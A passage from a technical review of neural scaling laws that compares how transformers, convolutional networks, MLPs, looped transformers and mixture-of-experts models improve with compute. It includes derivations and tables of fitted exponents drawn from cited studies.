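*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same line of work, contains a clear case in which architecture changes the exponent. It uses invented languages in which each sentence is generated by a tree. One hidden symbol expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. Each symbol has $m$ equally likely expansions. The network predicts the last token from the other 15, and its predictions improve as it infers hidden symbols higher up the tree.

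A transformer has to detect correlations between the last token and groups of visible tokens. These weaken quickly with distance in the tree, so each additional level requires $m^2$ times as much data. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a rule learned in one place works everywhere. It can then look for the stronger correlations with hidden symbols it has already inferred, and each additional level requires only $m$ times as much data.

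Learning another level removes the same fraction of the remaining loss for both networks, so the convolutional network's exponent is twice the transformer's. One of the languages had 16 symbols at each level and four expansions per symbol, and learning each new level cut the reducible loss to a quarter. The transformer needed 16 times as much data to learn each new level, and the convolutional network needed four times as much, which gives exponents of 0.5 and 1.

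The training curves agreed with these predictions. Changing the transformer's optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, moved its curve sideways without changing the slope. Cagnetta and colleagues also tried a network that kept the convolutional network's local windows but had separate weights at each position. The later part of its curve had the same slope as the transformer's, so the convolutional network's advantage came mainly from sharing weights across positions.

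The comparison favored the convolutional network because its windows lined up exactly with the branches of the tree, and real sentences have no such fixed structure. The transformers also had no feed-forward stages. The result still shows that architecture can affect the exponent and that self-attention doesn't always have the best one, but it isn't evidence that convolution would beat attention on ordinary text.

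### The universality hypothesis

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's language models share fixed exponents that hardly depend on the details of either data or architecture. Theirs is a position paper, which combines the results of three earlier studies into a hypothesis and acknowledges that it needs more testing. The proposed law is

$$L - L_0 = c_\tau\,\tau^{-1/3} + c_m\,m^{-1} + c_\ell\,\ell^{-1}$$

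Here $m$ is the width of the network (the number of entries in each token's vector), $\ell$ is the number of layers, $L_0$ is the irreducible loss, and $\tau$ measures training progress as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Data, architecture and training settings can change the coefficients $c_\tau$, $c_m$ and $c_\ell$, but the exponents stay the same. The formula is meant for large, well-trained models, where other terms should be small.

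The training term comes from the softmax at the output of the network, which is separate from the softmax inside self-attention. A language model ends by computing a score for every possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Usually only a few tokens are plausible, so the model has to learn scores that are far apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, showed that this becomes steadily harder. Let $s$ be the spread of the scores. Once $s$ is large, the loss falls as $1/s$, and its gradient, which drives the updates, falls as $1/s^2$. Training therefore increases $s$ at the rate

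$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

Therefore $s^3$ grows in proportion to $\tau$, so $s$ grows as $\tau^{1/3}$ and the loss falls as $\tau^{-1/3}$. The derivation uses a single-layer network, but the same exponent appeared in a multilayer perceptron that classified handwritten digits.

The predicted exponent matches real language models better than the explanation for it does. In Pythia, a family of openly released transformers, the spread of the scores grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped growing, but the loss kept falling at the same pace. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to changes in the direction of the weights rather than their size, but they couldn't derive the one-third law for that case.

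The width term depends on superposition, in which a network represents more features than its vectors have entries. The features can't all point in perpendicular directions, so they interfere with one another. When many directions share $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about $1/m$, and the error is also proportional to $1/m$. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, confirmed this in a small network that compresses a list of features and reconstructs it. But they also found that when the network represented only the most common features, the exponent depended on how quickly the feature frequencies fell, much as in the quantization model. Very uneven frequencies changed the exponent even with strong superposition.

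For the depth term, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, examined how each layer of a language model changes a token's vector. Apart from the first and last, the layers made small changes of similar size, which were smaller in deeper models. The directions of successive changes were only weakly related. The layers therefore look like similar estimators whose errors partly cancel. The average of $\ell$ independent errors has a variance proportional to $1/\ell$, so the loss falls as $1/\ell$. If the layers had instead been steps along a smooth path, the loss could have fallen as $1/\ell^3$.

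The compute exponent follows in a few lines. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, and the best shape keeps $m$ and $\ell$ in a fixed ratio, so both grow as $N^{1/3}$. The width and depth terms then combine into one that falls as $N^{-1/3}$. If the model sees each text once, $\tau$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, which gives

$$L = \frac{c_N}{N^{1/3}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + L_0$$

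With $C = 6ND$ fixed, the loss is lowest when the first two terms are equal. Both $N$ and $D$ then grow as $C^{1/2}$, so the reducible loss falls as $(C^{1/2})^{-1/3} = C^{-1/6}$. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^6$, or 64, times the compute.

Liu and Gore tested the law on Pythia, the models from the Chinchilla study, and Farseer, a family of models built for a study of scaling. The fixed exponents fitted all three well. Liu and Gore also ran a stricter test in which they let the exponents vary.

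| Models | Exponent for training time or data (predicted 0.333) | Exponents for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.31 to 0.37 | Not estimated |
| Chinchilla | 0.34 | Width 0.87, depth 0.97 (predicted 1 and 1) |
| Farseer | 0.349 | Parameters 0.30 (predicted 0.333) |

The match is close but not exact. Farseer's parameter exponent is about three standard errors below the prediction, and its two exponents together imply a compute exponent of 0.161 instead of 0.167. Liu and Gore also left out 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs because they considered them undertrained. The largest gap in the evidence is that all three families are transformers, so the fits support the claim that transformers share an exponent but can't show whether any other architecture shares it.

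Liu and Gore's exponent for data is about twice what Cagnetta and colleagues derived from language statistics. They suggest that both could be right at different stages of training. The data would determine the exponent early on, while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the one-third law would apply once the predictions become sharp. If so, a gap in exponents between two architectures in small experiments might not persist in large ones.

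### What carries over without attention

None of the three toy models behind the universality hypothesis contains self-attention, so much of the argument should apply to other networks. A recurrent or convolutional language model normally ends with the same softmax and learns from the same loss, so its training should also follow the one-third law. It also has to represent many features in vectors of limited width, so the width term should still apply as long as superposition is strong.

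The depth term is less secure. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues derived it from a stack of feed-forward blocks with shortcuts, in which each block adds a small correction to a shared vector. A modern attention-free model built this way could keep the term. A stack of LSTM layers without shortcuts breaks the assumption, because each layer replaces the previous layer's output. A network fixed at one layer can't reduce the depth term, so its loss would level off above $L_0$. This might account for part of the LSTM's worse measured exponent, although the formula isn't meant for such shallow networks.

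Liu and Gore's law also has no term for context. The error from earlier context that a recurrent network loses might shrink at a different rate as the network's state grows. If that rate were slower than the others, it would eventually determine the compute exponent.

### Exponents that depend on both

The third answer comes from models simple enough to solve exactly. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) studies networks made of linear attention, which omits the softmax and uses the raw products of queries and keys as weights. Each prompt contains example inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. In effect, each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

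Whether depth helps depends on the data. If the inputs have the same pattern of correlations in every prompt, the network can store that pattern in its weights, and one layer is enough for long prompts. The stored solution works badly when the pattern changes. If the pattern is rotated at random from one prompt to the next, the network needs a more general method, and additional layers keep improving it. Bordelon and colleagues then obtain a loss with separate power-law terms for training time, width, depth and context length. This form resembles Liu and Gore's law, but the exponents depend on the data.

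Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give the depth exponent explicitly for a network that repeats the same layer. Suppose the inputs vary less and less along successive directions, with variance $k^{-a}$ along the $k$-th, and the hidden rule's weights have variance $k^{-b}$. The exponent is then

$$\frac{a+b-1}{a}$$

With $a = 2$, it is 1 for $b = 1$ and 1.5 for $b = 2$. The architecture is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the data.

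Peng and colleagues then restored the softmax. A single softmax layer solved this task, because it could put nearly all its weight on the one example that matched the new input. On a harder task, where the answer was the average of the outputs for the two most similar examples, linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. Softmax attention kept improving roughly as $1/\ell$ for every pattern of data they tried, and in several settings it approached a level 12 to 18 times lower.

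These experiments are the closest theory comes to showing that scaling requires self-attention. Removing the softmax changed how the loss fell with depth, and on the harder task the loss plateaued. But the linear networks had no nonlinear operations, whereas practical attention-free models have gates and feed-forward stages that might let them pick out relevant tokens. The tasks also consist entirely of finding matching examples, which is what softmax attention does best. Predicting ordinary text depends on many other abilities, so a failure at matching might account for only a small part of an attention-free model's total loss.

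### The spread among transformers

Barkeshli and colleagues provide a useful check on all these theories because they controlled the structure of the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. The loss followed a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, even though neither the walks nor the links did. The loss can therefore follow a power law without one in the data.

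The data still affected the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues generated artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before, then used small language models to generate progressively more realistic text. The parameter exponent fell from 0.98 for the simplest text to about 0.50 for real text, while the data exponent changed much less. The simplest text is very unpredictable, so Liu and Gore could reply that their law doesn't apply to it. But on real text, the average data exponent ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 across experiments, always above one third. The models were small, with contexts of 50 or 100 tokens, and may be too small for the law to apply.

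The training recipe also had an effect. With a different rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to the width of the network, the parameter exponent for real text rose from 0.35 to 0.50 and the data exponent fell from 0.51 to 0.41. The context length and batch size also differed, so the rule may not be the only cause. Together, these averages imply compute exponents of about 0.21 before the change and 0.22 after it, so a large change in the parameter or data exponent can almost disappear when only compute is measured.

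Reported compute exponents for transformers on text vary by a factor of four.

| Experiments and method | Irreducible loss | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Assumed to be zero | 0.050 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, modern transformer | Fixed at 1.9 | 0.093 |
| Chinchilla, original formula | Fitted, 1.69 | 0.15 |
| Chinchilla data, neural network used for the fit | Fitted | 0.16 |
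| Chinchilla data, original type of formula refitted | Fitted, 1.82 | 0.178 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers | Fitted, 2.80 | 0.212 |

Three of these rows use the same set of Chinchilla experiments, so the fitting method alone moved the exponent from 0.15 to 0.178. Changing the text can also make about as much difference as changing the architecture. The exponent that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted for WikiText is 76 percent of the one for TinyStories, and the LSTM's compute exponent in Gundlach and colleagues' study was 72 percent of the transformer's. This is another reason to compare architectures only in matched experiments.

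### How the irreducible loss distorts a comparison

Even a matched comparison can give the wrong exponents if the fit uses the wrong irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a constant term for the irreducible loss, and leaving it out nearly halved the parameter exponent. Liu, Liu and colleagues suspect the same problem affected Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of 0.095, about a third of the 0.28 in the Chinchilla formula.

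The size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose the true law has exponent $\alpha$ and irreducible loss $L_0$, but a researcher subtracts some other constant $E$ before measuring the slope. At loss $L$, the apparent exponent is

$$\alpha_{\text{apparent}} = \alpha \, \frac{L - L_0}{L - E}$$

The error depends on $L$, so it differs between two architectures with different losses. Suppose a stronger design has a loss of 3.0 and a weaker one 3.4 at the same compute, and the true irreducible loss is 1.7 unless the table gives another value.

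| True situation | Constant subtracted | Apparent exponent, stronger design | Apparent exponent, weaker design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exponents 0.15 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.075 |
| Both exponents 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.195 | 0.182 |
| Exponents 0.15 and 0.13 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Both exponents 0.15, but the weaker design levels off at 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.150 | 0.132 |

In the first two rows, the designs scale equally well, but the weaker one appears to improve faster if the constant is too low and more slowly if it is too high. In the third row, a real difference in exponents disappears from the fit. In the last row, the weaker design has the same exponent but a higher floor, which shows up in the fit as a worse exponent. Fitting a separate constant for each design would help only if the runs came close enough to the floor to show where it is, and small experiments rarely do.

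The compute multiplier is a safer measure because it compares designs at the same total loss, which requires no estimate of the floor. But a multiplier that keeps growing doesn't show whether the weaker design has a worse exponent or is approaching a plateau.

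## Do architectures keep their rank as they grow, in language and in images?

Fitted exponents are fragile, but researchers can also train many architectures at several sizes and check whether their ranking changes. If the architectures all share an exponent and an irreducible loss, the ranking should stay the same.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of how language architectures scale, in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the architectures' ranking changes with size. They concluded that the standard transformer gains most from size, though other designs beat it at some sizes.

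### Ten language architectures

The models followed the layout of T5, a Google transformer with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Tay and colleagues trained each one for $2^{19}$ steps (about 524,000) on C4, with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule. They then trained it for 100,000 more steps on a mixture of language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, and measured its accuracy. For each architecture, they fitted straight lines relating loss and accuracy to the number of operations in a forward pass.

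| Architecture | Main change to the standard transformer | Slope for loss | Slope for task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | Applies the same layers repeatedly | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GLU-Transformer | Adds gates to the feed-forward stages | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Funnel Transformer | Shortens the sequence inside the encoder | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Evolved Transformer | Adds convolutions, in a layout found by automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
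| MoS-Transformer | Mixes several softmaxes at the output | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Lightweight convolution | Mixes only neighbouring tokens | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | Mixes encoder tokens with fixed learned weights | 0.32 | -0.03 |
| Performer | Uses a form of linear attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | Uses a mixture of experts | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT | Shares one set of weights across all layers | 0.08 | -0.12 |

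These slopes are roughly the drop in loss for each tenfold increase in operations (0.54 for the standard transformer), not the exponents of a power law. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the extra compute went into larger networks, not more text.

The slopes also depend on which sizes went into each fit. Loss falls more steeply among the smallest models than among large ones, and the main results include a 16-million-parameter transformer but no MLP-Mixer of that size. Between about 60 million and 2.9 billion parameters, the transformer's loss fell from 2.02 to 1.49 and the Mixer's from 2.15 to 1.61, so the Mixer improved about as much despite its lower slope. Tay and colleagues warn in a footnote that they scaled the largest Switch Transformer badly, and a line through its other four sizes has a slope of about 0.50. For Performer, a line through the main results has a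 slope of 0.49, compared with 0.25 in the original fit, perhaps because that fit included variants from the appendix.

The losses themselves are better evidence that ranks change. Lightweight convolution's loss was only 0.03 higher than the transformer's at the smallest size but 0.26 higher at the largest, even though it used a fifth more operations there. The Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss than the transformer at the smallest size and a higher one at every other size. Performer's loss was higher throughout and nearly stopped improving. When both designs grew from about 220 million to 740 million parameters, Performer's loss fell only from 2.23 to 2.16, while the transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

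An architecture with a lower slope can still be the better model, though. The GLU-Transformer had a lower loss than the standard transformer at every size except the largest, where the two tied. Its slope was lower because its loss was already lower at the smallest size.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of how well different architectures learned the later tasks. Five of the models had almost the same loss, but their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language-understanding tests, differed by up to 19 points.

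| Model | Parameters | Loss | SuperGLUE score | Score on questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Switch Transformer | 29.6 billion | 1.62 | 75.2 | 87.5 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.86 billion | 1.61 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

Tay and colleagues suggest that convolutional models score poorly because many SuperGLUE tasks require the encoder to compare two pieces of text, such as a question and a passage, which convolutions aren't equipped to do. The same explanation may apply to the Mixer, whose mixing weights depend on a token's position, not its content.

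The scaling hypothesis is about capability, so a power law in loss supports it only as far as loss predicts capability. Loss predicted capability fairly well among similar transformers. The Mixer's loss improved steadily as it grew, but its score on GLUE, an easier set of tests, was lower at 2.86 billion parameters than at 67 million.

### Which verdicts have aged

The Switch Transformer's low slope no longer describes mixture-of-experts models, which are now common among the largest language models. Gated feed-forward stages are now standard too. Performer uses an early kind of linear attention, and its failure is little evidence about modern fixed-state layers, which have much finer control over what they store and discard. ALBERT's decline is probably due in part to an unusual choice by Tay and colleagues, who made its encoder and decoder share weights.

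The shared training settings are another reason for caution. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that this sensitivity fades as models grow. Scaling laws appeared in their small models only after an extensive search for the best settings. Tay and colleagues did not run such a search for each design, so the ranking of their smallest models may partly reflect which designs suited the T5 recipe.

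But poor settings should hurt a design most at small sizes, so it would seem to improve faster as it grew. Lightweight convolution fell behind as it grew, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation, unless the settings were especially bad for its large versions.

### How the yardstick changes the ranking

The ranking also depends on whether models are compared at equal operations or equal parameters. The Universal Transformer has a lower slope than the standard transformer when plotted against operations (0.50 against 0.54), but a higher one when plotted against parameters (0.56 against 0.47). It reuses layers, and applying a layer three times triples the arithmetic without adding parameters, so a comparison at equal parameters gives the Universal Transformer extra compute.

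A mixture of experts has the opposite bias. A Switch Transformer with 2 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.66, better than the 1.75 of a standard transformer that used nearly as many operations. It did worse than a standard transformer with roughly as many parameters (2.9 billion), which reached 1.49 but used five times the operations.

An equal number of operations doesn't guarantee equal training time either. The largest Universal Transformer used a fifth fewer operations than the 738-million-parameter standard transformer, but it completed 1.6 training steps a second, compared with 3.6 for the standard transformer. At those speeds, its full run took about 91 hours and the standard transformer's took about 40.

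Convolutional networks can differ from one another just as much. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) compares EfficientNet-B0, a network designed to need little arithmetic, with the older ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B0 used less than a tenth of the operations but processed slightly fewer images per second on the same graphics card (510 against 536). *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) therefore distinguishes between a network's accuracy per operation, which is a property of the network, and the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves, which also depends on the hardware and software.

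A company that serves a model to millions of people may care more about the cost of inference, which means running the model after training. Here too, different measures give different results. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) points out that a model with shared layers takes up little memory when it runs, but training it requires as much memory for intermediate results as training a model without sharing. In a language model, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens also take up memory, and the parameter count doesn't determine how many there are.

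Comparing architectures at equal training compute is the most relevant test of the scaling hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about how much performance improves with more compute. Comparing them at equal parameter counts is the least useful when designs reuse their weights or leave many of them idle. Training time matters to whoever pays for the chips, but a ranking by time may change with the next generation of hardware.

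Researchers have recently applied stricter standards of comparison to looped transformers, the successors of the Universal Transformer. According to *SMELT* (2026), most earlier studies matched only parameter counts, so their reported gains mixed the benefit of the design with that of extra compute. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) likewise argues for comparison at equal pretraining compute.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) puts a number on the trade-off. It compares models that apply a block of layers one, two, four or eight times, at six compute budgets up to $2.15 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and fits

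$$L = E + A\left(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}\right)^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

Here $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of parameters inside the loop, $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number outside it, and $r$ is the number of passes. If $\varphi$ were 1, a block used four times would be equivalent to four separate blocks, which would take the same compute. If $\varphi$ were 0.5, it would be equivalent to only two, so looping would save parameters but waste compute.

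In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), models with two loops nearly matched the best ordinary transformers at equal compute, with substantially fewer parameters outside the token table. This result is more favorable to looping than the early findings but doesn't overturn them, since Tay and colleagues had already found that extra repetitions added operations without improving the Universal Transformer.

*Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) found that, at matched compute, sharing weights worked better for image generation and 3D reconstruction than for language. A ranking of architectures based on text may therefore not hold for images.

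### Convolution against attention in images

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. When vision transformers overtook convolutional networks around 2021, many researchers concluded that transformers scaled better. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) challenged that view with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with modernised components that competed with the leading vision transformers of the time.

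*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test at large scale. The Google DeepMind team trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, using amounts of compute that differed by a factor of about 275. They tuned the learning rate separately for each length of training. The loss followed a power law in compute, and the best strategy was to increase model size and training length at the same rate, as the Chinchilla work had found for language. They then trained the networks further on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, and compared them with published vision transformers.

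| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Hours on TPU-v4 cores | Hours on TPU-v3 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | Over 500,000 |

TPUs are Google's AI chips. The convolutional network, an NFNet, used slightly fewer TPU hours than the transformers of similar accuracy on the newer chip and slightly more on the older one. The paper prints the NFNet's TPU-v3 figure as 250, evidently a slip for 250,000. Smith and colleagues had optimised the NFNets for the newer chip, and several of the hours are estimates.

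The result shows that a pure convolutional network can reach the same accuracy with a large compute budget, but not that the exponents are equal, because Smith and colleagues fitted no matching curve for transformers. The networks also reach about 90 percent accuracy on ImageNet, which leaves little room for them to differ. The vision transformers had trained on a somewhat smaller version of the image collection, which complicates the comparison.

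Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one that is expressive enough and has stable gradients. The gradient condition resembles the stability items on Amodei's list. Researchers can check it before they scale a design, but it is harder to check in advance whether a model is expressive enough.

Each design wins some recent comparisons. Convolution's clearest successes are in diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it step by step to form an image. Ai, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *DiCo*, noticed that attention in several trained image generators concentrated on nearby patches, so most of its long-range comparisons seemed unnecessary. They built convolutional generators at four sizes to match DiT, a standard family of diffusion transformers, and trained them with the same settings.

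After 400,000 steps, the convolutional models had better image quality at every size and used 70 to 75 percent as many operations. Their score on a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones was 27 percent lower at the smallest size and 40 percent lower at the largest, so convolution showed no sign of losing its advantage with scale. In the final versions, which used a technique that steers images towards the requested category, the gap at the largest matched size was much smaller, 2.05 against 2.27.

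However, replacing attention with convolution alone made the images worse. Ai and colleagues also had to add a mechanism that scales each feature according to its average over the whole image, and they used a different overall layout, which processes the image at several resolutions. The result shows that good image generation at these sizes doesn't require self-attention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of convolution. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) likewise found that replacing self-attention with a form of convolution improved another family of image generators across model sizes.

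In medical imaging, the better design depends on the task. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (*nnFoundation*, 2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans and tested them on 108 tasks. The convolutional network was better at outlining organs and locating abnormalities, which require precise positions. The transformer was better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and supporting written reports, although its lead over the best rival models in classification was within the margin of error. Large-scale training made the two designs' different strengths more pronounced.

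Developers also use the designs together. For *DINOv3* (2025), Meta trained a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, then trained small ConvNeXt networks to reproduce its outputs, because convolution runs efficiently on many devices. On a test of labelling every pixel, the smallest ConvNeXt scored 42.7 after this training, while the original version scored 24.8 with the same architecture, so the difference came from the training. Comparing attention with a convolutional network trained by an older method can therefore greatly overstate attention's advantage.

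### Plain perceptrons

Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are a harder test of the idea that any network will work. A plain MLP takes the pixels as one long list, with no built-in information about which ones are neighbours, so it would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. MLP-Mixer has more built-in structure, because it divides an image into patches and processes each with the same weights.

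Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained plain MLPs with up to 124 million parameters on a single graphics card. Without pretraining, their best MLP classified 75 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, an easy ten-category test, compared with 93 percent for a small convolutional network. Pretraining on about 12 million images raised the MLP to 95 percent. On ImageNet it still reached only 52 percent, even when they averaged its predictions over 100 crops of each image.

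The error fell as a power law in compute, $C$, so these MLPs didn't plateau in the range tested. The ideal number of parameters grew as $C^{0.35}$ and the ideal number of examples as $C^{0.65}$, while Chinchilla-style scaling for transformers increases both at about the same rate. Bachmann and colleagues attribute this difference to the MLP's lack of built-in assumptions, which more examples have to make up for.

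Part of the missing knowledge came from the training procedure. Bachmann and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped and blended the images, which taught the network that an object stays the same when it moves. One MLP pretrained on 12 million images did worse on CIFAR-10 without these changes than the best MLP trained on CIFAR-10 alone did with them. Scale helped, but so did the human knowledge about images that these changes added to the data instead of the architecture.

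Gwern's bibliography *Fully-Connected Neural Nets* describes MLPs as a possible future "Bitter Lesson", a reference to Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more compute tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. Gwern reasons that a more general design should start with a worse coefficient but may have a similar or better exponent and overtake later, as vision transformers overtook convolutional networks. Researchers have put far less work into MLPs, and small flaws in a design or its settings can ruin its scaling. No large experiment has shown MLPs levelling off.

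Gwern also notes that attention takes up a shrinking share of the computation as transformers grow. This is true of the part of attention that compares tokens, if the context stays short. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, comparing tokens takes about 11 percent as much computation as the layers' weight matrices in a network 768 units wide with a context of 1,024 tokens, and about 1.4 percent as much in GPT-3. But longer contexts raise the share again, and attention can be essential even when it is a small share of the computation.

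Critics reply that researchers have tried MLPs and that failures rarely get published. They also point out that an ordinary EfficientNet needs about half the operations of Bachmann and colleagues' MLP for similar accuracy, and that its advantage grows with image resolution. Gwern answers that a worse coefficient is what one would expect at this stage. That answer is consistent, but it means that a deficit at any one size isn't evidence against MLPs. Only a comparison of slopes could provide such evidence, and Bachmann and colleagues didn't train convolutional networks or transformers across the same budgets.

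The point about resolution is more damaging because it follows from the design. Bachmann and colleagues shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers at three colour values per pixel, so a first layer 1,024 units wide needed about 12.6 million weights. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same layer would need about 154 million, more than their largest network has in total. A convolutional layer uses the same small set of weights at every position, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the image.

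### When a built-in assumption helps

In the invented languages of Cagnetta and colleagues, such sharing gave the convolutional network an advantage that grew with each level of the tree. The number of example sentences needed to infer the hidden symbols $\ell$ levels above the visible tokens is proportional to $m^{2\ell+1}$ for a transformer and $m^{\ell+2}$ for the convolutional network, where $m$ is the number of ways each symbol can expand. At the first level both expressions equal $m^3$, so the two designs need about the same amount of data, and an experiment that stopped there would have found no difference. When each symbol can expand in four ways, the convolutional network needs a quarter as much data as the transformer at the second level and a sixteenth as much at the third.

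The transformer learned the same structure as the convolutional network but needed more examples. Cagnetta and colleagues tested what each trained network represented by changing the hidden symbols in a sentence, or by keeping a symbol and changing only how it expanded. Both networks had learned to respond to the symbol and largely ignore how it expanded.

Real sentences don't have the fixed tree structure that gave convolution its advantage here, and a word's meaning may depend on something several sentences earlier. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention's flexibility might be better suited to trees of varying shape. Tay and colleagues found the reverse order on real web text, where lightweight convolution fell further behind the transformer as both grew.

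## How do depth, width and sparsity change what compute buys?

Designers can change how much a transformer gains from its parameters and compute without removing self-attention. They can trade width for depth, leave most parameters unused for each token, run the same layers several times, or change how outputs pass between layers. Two transformers with the same number of parameters can therefore differ twentyfold in training compute. Liu and Gore predict that none of these changes will affect the scaling exponents, but they have not tested this.

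### Depth and width

Liu and Gore's law suggests why Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss. In the law, width $m$ and depth $\ell$ contribute $c_m/m + c_\ell/\ell$ to the loss. Since $N$ is about $12m^2\ell$, doubling the width costs as many parameters as quadrupling the depth. If we hold $N$ fixed, substitute $\ell = N/12m^2$ and set the derivative to zero, the best shape is

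$$\frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}$$

$N$ cancels out, so the best ratio of width to depth is the same at every model size. For the Chinchilla models it is about 64, so a network 4,096 units wide would have 64 layers. Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer also have ratios near 64, but this is weak confirmation because their designers had probably already tried several shapes.

Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 keeps the reducible loss within 5 percent of its minimum. But with their compute exponent of one sixth, making up a 5 percent deficit takes about a third more compute.

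Researchers also dispute whether the ratio of width to depth should stay constant. Bordelon and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that engineers often scale width and depth together, although existing theory couldn't show that this is the best use of compute. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that it isn't. They estimate from 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters that the best depth grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.12}$ and the best width as $C^{0.34}$. A thousandfold increase in compute would then raise the best ratio of width to depth about 4.6 times.

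In their most striking comparison, a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The $12m^2\ell$ parameter count implies width-to-depth ratios of roughly 45 and 130, and Liu and Gore's formula predicts almost no difference in loss between them. Either the formula omits some effect of very large depth, or the deeper model trained badly.

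On particle-physics data, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) found that the best ratio of width to depth grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count between 10 million and 100 million parameters, which amounts to adding width while keeping depth constant. The best shape may therefore depend on the data as well as the network.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward stage of a dense transformer with many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router. The router multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. It sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Many designs also include a shared expert that every token uses. Designers must keep the router from overusing a few experts, for instance by raising the scores of those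 that have received too few tokens.

The model then has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, the ones that a given token uses, determine the arithmetic. Training compute is about $6N_{\text{active}}D$. A model with 1 trillion total and 50 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{24}$$

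operations. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need $6 \times 10^{25}$, or 20 times as much, for the same text.

The cheaper model isn't as good as the dense one of the same total size. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law at Amazon to expert models with up to 79 billion total parameters. With $S$ for the fraction of parameters that a token leaves idle, and $G$ for how many times narrower each expert is than the feed-forward stage it replaces, the law is

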